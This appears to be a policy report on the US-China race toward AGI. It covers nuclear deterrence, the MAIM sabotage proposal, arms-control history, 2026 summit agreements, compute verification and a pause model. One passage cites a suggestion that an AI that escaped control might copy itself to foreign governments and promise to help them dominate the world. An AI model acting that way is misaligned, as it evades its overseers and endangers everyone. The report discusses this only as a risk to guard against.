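Nuclear powers do not always answer serious attacks with nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and used them to hit bombers at Russian airfields, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. But the two countries were already at war, so this is weak evidence of how China would react to missile strikes on its data centres in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over software that seems harmless. They also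 note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba.

American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. In August 2026 CNAS urged the US government to consider how it could stop China from reaching AGI first, and listed military strikes on data centres as an option. It also urged officials to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless because it would mean bombing data centres for what China might do with them later.

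#### Attacking to keep a monopoly

A country that already had AGI would have less doubt about the technology's value and might have new weapons, so it might attack before its rivals could catch up. A Lawfare article describes how it might deploy millions of expertly piloted drones, and hackers equal to a hundred million Alan Turings. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, when the Soviets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, unless AGI also protected the attacker.

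### Could AI make a nuclear first strike work?

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched or shoot down nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at about the same time. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it.

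Small chances of failure add up in such an operation. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per target, that chance rises only to about 82 percent.

The defender can also make the task harder without having AGI of its own:

- It can build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.
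- If AI made the oceans transparent, it could put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. Fearon mentions Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.
- If missile defences became very good, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones or bombs smuggled into the rival's cities. Worries about American missile defence already appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

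If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would not let a country with AGI safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 percent of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. The weaker side can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome.

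Others think AI could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a first strike could become feasible if AI made satellites, space-based missile defences and accurate weapons much cheaper. Engineers already know how to build all of these, but no country could afford them on the necessary scale. Missile defences would also let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) likewise warns that a large lead in AI could weaken deterrence.

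Such an attack would still be extremely risky. Analysts estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 nuclear warheads. A first strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI might improve an attacker's abilities without ever making success nearly certain. They consider cyberattacks the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Using AI to find a command bunker 700 metres underground wouldn't destroy it, but hackers might cut its links to the missiles.

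Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. He expects defenders to adapt, but AI might improve an attacker's sensors much faster than a navy can replace its submarines. Adding decoys and improving procedures would be quicker than replacing them. Fearon accepts that this contest between attack and defence could itself be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike is less likely than a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. In such a crisis, a false belief that AI had found the submarines could be as dangerous as a true one.

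### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. Expecting this should deter every state from trying.

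The main trigger is what the proposal's supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human help. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine China about to reach this point before the United States. They argue that Washington would have reason to threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, because China could dominate the United States if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

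A state could respond in increasingly serious ways:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its power or cooling.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy its data centres.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the early steps would usually be enough. Their summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, recommends that states explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends that states build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance.

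MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must not do | Use its weapons | Finish building a dominant AI |
| When its rival acts | After an attack, or when one is under way | Before the project succeeds |
| Warning signs | Missile launches, which satellites and radar can detect | Progress in software, which is gradual and mostly hidden |
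| Punishment | Destruction of cities | Delay or loss of a project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres |

MAIM would therefore conflict with Burdette and Demelash's advice to reinforce and scatter data centres. Doing so would make a preventive attack less tempting, but it would also make the threat of sabotage less convincing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and leave their cities exposed. MAIM's supporters also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would be easier to contain but perhaps more tempting. Mueller notes that building near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more credible.

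### Would sabotage work?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was among the first critiques of MAIM. One of its objections is that retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player may give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China's best AI project were far behind America's, China could gain from an exchange that destroyed both.

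*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three critics, raises further objections. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of targets that make up the other's AI industry. Neither is likely to know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat of sabotage might not slow anyone down, since a country that expected to reach superintelligence before its rival could act would have reason to hurry.

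Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. A missile launch is sudden and unmistakable, but a state watching a rival's AI could easily act too early or too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the idea needed changes before it could deter anyone. He wanted an earlier trigger, because an intelligence recursion might be hard to recognize and too fast to stop.

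In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They say states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had a theory of it, so states should agree on measures that make the threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to the objection that MAIM would create a new danger. It is less helpful against the objection that sabotage would fail, because a government may be unable to stop a project however badly it wants to.

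The lack of a clear trigger is a more serious problem for MAIM than the existence of hundreds of targets. A state would not have to destroy its rival's whole AI industry, only keep disrupting the few sites that could train the most advanced models. Events in 2026 have made the trigger problem easier to see. METR estimates that AI has already greatly accelerated progress at Anthropic, but no government has publicly treated this as the start of an intelligence recursion. Supporters of MAIM can reply that people still direct the research, but their role could keep shrinking without any single moment when a rival would feel obliged to act.

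Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack. Unlike MAIM, this strategy does not depend on knowing exactly how close a rival is to AGI, but it would do little to stop a reckless project.

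### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to predict how rivals would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and so avoid some misunderstandings.

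Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. The nuclear powers had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways of talking in a crisis. AI could change the military situation within weeks or months, and a government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike on incomplete information. He also expects haste to weaken safety and security. As a remedy, he favors common standards, with ways to check compliance and rewards for taking part.

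Kreps's argument depends on openness, because rushing in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to think. She assumes they could follow their rivals' progress through published tests and the size of their data centres, though she admits each would be tempted to hide what it had. Even openness may not calm them, since it made highly decisive races more dangerous in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. AGI could also help with diplomacy only after it arrived, while the temptation to launch a preventive attack would probably be greatest just before.

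The two also disagreed about dates. In 2025, Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Recent forecasts are much closer to Brundage's. If these forecasts are right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so governments would gain little by shortening it further.

### How the dangers feed one another

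Rendall and colleagues argue that a race exposes each country to three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, war, and human loss of control over AI. Trying to escape one danger can increase the others. A government that fears being overtaken may cut safety work, which makes loss of control more likely. If it pulls ahead, it gives its rival a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues make this last point against Aschenbrenner's plan for a commanding American lead, which seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war.

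Rivalry could also help an AI system that had escaped control. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race would be the most tempted to accept. In a less hostile world, the same government might instead warn the country the AI had escaped from.

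Leaders' beliefs about AI affect the three dangers differently. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is unlikely to start a war over it, but is also unlikely to insist on strong safeguards. A leader who believes it is coming and that the winner will control it has the most reason to race or attack. A leader who expects the winner to lose control of it has less reason to race but might still want to sabotage a rival.

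If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, it could reduce the fear of being overtaken, since a country that could still deter an invasion would have less to lose by coming second. Deterrence would not protect anyone against losing control of AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on that risk, and he doubts that it is useful to define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine can still be likely. They recommend research on controlling AI, which a country can do alone and share with its rivals.

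## Can the United States and China agree to limit the race?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit how fast either develops AI, and President Trump rejects global rules. Cold War rivals did agree to limits despite deep distrust, but it took many years, and they mostly limited things they could observe from a distance. A pause in AI development would need inspectors inside data centres, and it would probably become harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

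### How Cold War rivals reached limits

The first attempt to limit the nuclear arms race by agreement failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American delegate to the United Nations, proposed that an international authority take over every dangerous part of nuclear technology, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to admit inspectors and end its own secret bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. An American offer to freeze AI at its present level would put China in a similar position.

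The two sides made more progress after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both. During the crisis, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline. The agreement limited no weapons and required no inspections. The hotline proved useful in 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship.

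In August 1963 the superpowers and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Both superpowers then did most of their testing underground, so the treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

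Satellites made the 1972 arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union possible. The two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers, limited missile defences, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But satellite images showed only the missile silos, not how many warheads each missile carried. The agreements did not limit warheads, and both sides fitted more of them to each missile. A limit on AI chips could have the same weakness if developers responded by finding better ways to train models.

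The worst failure was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 without any provision for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Some AI research is as hard to police as germ research, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building for reasons that look harmless.

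*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) as perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI, because of its detailed technical rules and elaborate checks. Inspectors from each side visited the other's missile bases. The treaty took nine years to negotiate. Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the terms, so even a well-designed inspection system depends on both governments continuing to support it.

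### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised way to manage risk. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement has no means of enforcement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration.

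Trump restarted the process when he visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The administration also endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. Here, "strategic stability" covers trade and general good relations as well as neither side having a reason to strike first.

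The most concrete agreement came during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials had already held one AI session that month as part of trade talks.

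The two announcements differ in wording. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English list still calls it AI. A bigger problem is that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. For example, it is unclear whether Washington would have to report that an American model had broken into a Chinese bank during a test, or how soon and in how much detail.

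Beijing wants to go further than Washington. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

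Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced tighter chip controls. Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no agreement on a specific safety mechanism.

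American officials described a fuller agreement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Such an agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all major military action, but Bessent's claim is weak evidence of a shared commitment until China confirms it.

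| Subject | United States | China | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 | A statement without checks |
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed | Agreed | Next session due in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed | "Incident" undefined |
| Humans involved in major military action | Announced by Bessent | No matching announcement | Unconfirmed |
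| "Minimum guardrails" | Announced by Trump | No matching announcement | Undefined |
| Global rules for AI | Rejected | Proposed | No agreement |

Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue's November session took place. Around November 10, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the dialogue and the warning channel (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but he described no meeting. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen can't replace that session, because specialists need to work out the details of an incident channel.

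Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. They have much else to settle, since their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The summit itself is unlikely to produce AI rules, since Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had stripped down the agenda.

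### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on AI development would need verification, unlike a dialogue. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a system that would limit the compute used for training, gather AI chips into fewer places, restrict some research, and include international checks.

Inspectors would start by counting chips, which is easier because only a few companies can make advanced ones. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments track chips and keep the supply chain concentrated now, in case they later decide to restrain AI. The growth of a separate Chinese chip industry makes both harder. Washington can ask Nvidia and TSMC for their records, but it would have to trust Huawei's or send inspectors to the factories.

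Inspectors would also have to confirm that each country was using its declared chips as agreed. They would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips in a data centre were breaking the rules, a random check of *n* chips would catch at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre were being used in breach of the rules, checking 300 randomly chosen chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, even in a centre with a million chips.

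Finding undeclared data centres is harder. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could do that many in a hundred days. They would use about 40 megawatts of electricity, as much as more than 30,000 American homes, and would be difficult to hide from satellites and spies. But DeepSeek's 2025 breakthrough took only about 2,000 chips. As training methods improve, developers can train dangerous models at smaller, less visible sites, and they could also spread a project across several of them.

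Some proposals would restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that an agreement might have to ban work that would undermine its own inspections, such as methods for training a model across many scattered computers. Because ideas are harder to detect than buildings, inspectors would then face a problem similar to the one that undermined the Biological Weapons Convention.

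Inspectors must also avoid carrying away the secrets they see. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record digital fingerprints of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could later have the developer repeat a few randomly chosen training steps on equipment both sides trusted, and check whether the fingerprints matched. This would show whether the developer had described the training honestly, without the inspectors taking a copy of the model.

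Some of these tools exist, but nobody has assembled them into a system that rival governments could use:

| Task | Available now | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Makers' sales records, export licences, optional Nvidia software that shows roughly where a chip is | A register that both governments trust |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellite estimates of size and power, outside evaluators whom companies invite in | A right for foreign inspectors to enter |
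| Finding hidden training | Spying, signs of heavy electricity use | A reliable way to find small or scattered sites |
| Protecting secrets | Designs and early research | Tested equipment that neither side could secretly alter |

### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If inspectors catch one country secretly resuming development, the other can restart, but restarting helps only if that country still has time to protect its position.

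At first the leader has plenty of time. A follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need about 12 months to close the six-month gap, because it initially gets about four-fifths of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that began cheating after two years would need only 5.7 months, even though the visible gap had not changed.

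Gan then calculates how much inspection would deter cheating. Let *C* be a country's payoff when both keep the agreement, *T* its payoff from cheating successfully, and *R* its payoff from an open race, which follows if the other side catches it in time. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, honesty pays when

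*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) / *w*.

In Gan's example, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2 and *R* is 1. With 12 months to respond, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because the cheat's average payoff is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for honesty. A government that feared domination would want much better odds, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

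Inspection also reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m* in the example. A country will refuse inspection if this reduction leaves it with less from cooperating than the 1 it would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Inspection rate needed | Payoff after paying for inspection | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
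| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection would extend it to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only 11 months. If both countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research, with checks, it would last about 25 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these periods.

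More evenly matched rivals have less time to reach an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to start at Gan's baseline cost. This supports the view that an American lead could help a pause to last. Preventing copying may help more than restricting chips. Halving the rate at which the follower copies adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months.

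In Gan's model, a one-year mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. A pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, but the follower would overtake if that pause lasted more than a year. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI. If the follower's AI remained dangerous, the chance of catastrophe would be 79 percent even with a two-year mutual pause, because the follower would still have to complete its own development with weaker safety research.

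Gan has no evidence for the payoffs, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a disaster in itself. In the baseline, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the waiting leader, yet the leader would still finish first after restarting. The numbers matter less to the basic warning that, if a pause restricts research but lets data centres grow, each country has less and less time to respond to cheating. An agreement meant to last for years would probably have to limit chips too.

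### Why an agreement might fail

The American government does not want an agreement to limit the race. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition was unchanged and that later meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve the main conflicts. The meetings since then have largely matched this assessment.

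The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. A full list of data centres, for example, would show targets to anyone planning the kind of sabotage that supporters of MAIM propose. Gan counts only the money spent on inspection, so this security risk would make an agreement harder to reach than the model implies.

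China has also cut off communication when relations were bad. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A channel for AI incidents would be most valuable during such disputes. Attaching the AI dialogue to trade talks gives officials regular occasions to meet, but the next dispute over tariffs could then halt the dialogue too.

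Time may be the largest obstacle. Seventeen years passed between Baruch's proposal and the test ban, and another nine before the first limits on missiles. Some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even if Trump and Xi decided in Miami to seek a verified limit, inspectors could hardly be at work by then.

### Could fear or the wish for stability be enough?

Both countries face some of the same dangers from AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and that AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Neither government would lose an advantage by helping to prevent these dangers. The Cold War hotline succeeded because it also made both sides safer without putting either at a disadvantage.

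Fear also made the test ban possible, within a year of the Cuban crisis. But Gan's results suggest that fear can be too strong as well as too weak to support a pause. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than resume racing. The rival would know this, so the threat to resume would not deter it. If racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement works only between about the sixth and tenth months, after safety research has made a race more survivable. If the chance is 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days at the baseline cost of inspection.

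The wish for good relations has so far done more than fear of AI to bring the two countries to agreement. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) explains that Beijing wants to prolong the trade truce and gain time while its economy is under strain. Trump wants sales for American farmers and visible success at summits. China has also become more willing to discuss weapons. It had long refused three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, but Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks at their meeting in China on November 19.

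These motives could sustain modest cooperation. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds that talks between Washington and Beijing can last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical value in continuing. It proposes that officials agree on definitions, share information routinely, set rules for notification, and review incidents afterwards. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries exchange research and ideas before they negotiate, and discuss red lines only once they have rebuilt some trust.

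*The Closing Window* suggests that the two governments also tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. That would be a larger step, because it would begin to build the knowledge that inspectors need and might show each side that the other was not about to win. But both governments currently benefit from a period of calm, and negotiating a limit on AI would force them to discuss chips, spying and military secrets, the subjects most likely to end that calm.

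## What can other countries do?

No other country is close to the United States or China in frontier AI, but several control things the two leaders need or want, such as chip-making machines, cheap energy and rich markets. These countries can build their own computing centres, supply one of the leaders or host its computing centres, or press for international rules. So far their supplies have mostly helped the United States against China, and their declarations have slowed neither country. Smaller powers helped create the main nuclear treaty of the Cold War, but it restrained them much more than the superpowers.

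The economist Diane Coyle defines AI "middle powers" as all middle-income countries and the mostly rich members of the OECD, except the United States and China. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) cites estimates that American companies spent $471 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024, Chinese companies $119 billion, and British companies, in third place, $28 billion. Most middle powers accept that they will depend on the United States, China or both for some time, but they hope to reduce that dependence so that neither can easily coerce them.

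### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited companies to bid to build seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It wants them running by mid-2028. The Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The €10 billion includes matching funds from member states (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). When bidding opened, the EU had committed only about €1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

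If each chip matched Nvidia's B200, which has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, the seven sites together would equal 1.75 million H100s. That is about one and a half times what Epoch AI's figures imply for SpaceX's Colossus 2 today. But Europe would spread this capacity over seven sites, and American companies will have built much more by 2028.

The budget also looks tight. It comes to about $49,000 per chip, and in 2024 Nvidia's chief executive said chips of this generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. The rest would have to cover buildings, cooling and power connections. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China.

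The gigafactories would give Europe some protection against losing access to American models. When American export controls led Anthropic to shut off two models in June, foreign customers could do nothing. A hospital that ran an open-weight model in a European data centre could keep using it during such a shutdown. But the chips would still be American, so Washington could block replacements.

In theory, extra competitors make a race faster and more dangerous. The gigafactories probably won't have much of this effect soon, because no European developer is near the frontier. France's Mistral has fallen behind OpenAI and DeepSeek. The new centres could improve safety if independent researchers used them to test other countries' models, but the Commission's main aim is to catch up.

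Europe has more leverage as a market. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with the revenue Anthropic reported in February 2026, the maximum fine would be $420 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation. A company could avoid the Act by not selling a model in Europe, which would leave Europeans with worse AI. The Act also does little about a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own research, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

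### Dutch machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's AI chips, so American developers depend on ASML too. China has never received an EUV machine. The Dutch government let an export licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, and since 2023 it has also restricted some of ASML's older machines. These restrictions are a major reason Chinese factories produce so few advanced chips.

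The policy is expensive for the Netherlands, since more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 came from China. China can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and carmakers soon ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The dispute had little to do with AI, but it showed how quickly China can hurt a smaller economy.

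The Dutch restrictions slow China and help the United States keep its lead. They also give China a reason to build its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

The Netherlands could in principle slow both leaders by refusing to supply anyone with ASML's chipmaking machines, but it could hardly do so alone, because ASML makes its EUV light sources in California and buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and the country relies on the United States for its defence. A ban on new sales would take effect slowly, because factories would keep using the machines they had. Withholding spare parts and repairs would hurt them sooner. South Korea has similar leverage, since its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

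### Gulf data centres

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI, and Al Majalla reports that they made access to American chips a central subject of their talks with President Trump. They can offer American developers money, energy and fast construction. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power, more than a hundred times the 40 megawatts needed for the training run described earlier.

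In return, the host countries have had to choose sides. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Data centres can also become military targets, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain showed.

Hosting data centers speeds up the race by giving a leader more capacity than it could quickly build at home. It adds few competitors as long as American companies use most of the chips. A host could threaten to cut off the electricity, but Washington could then refuse to license more chips. The host's position is strongest when developers urgently need electricity and can't get it elsewhere.

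### Calls for common rules

Countries with no special supplies to offer can still try to change the rules. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Three appeals followed within about two months:

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November | UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November |
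|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | 6 countries and 10 companies at first | António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados |
| Main request or promise | Compulsory testing before release, and perhaps an international institution | Shared methods of evaluation, ways to shut models down, alerts about incidents | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight |
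| United States and China | Neither among the first signatories | Neither among the first signatories | Addressed to all UN members |
| Limit on speed | None | None | None |

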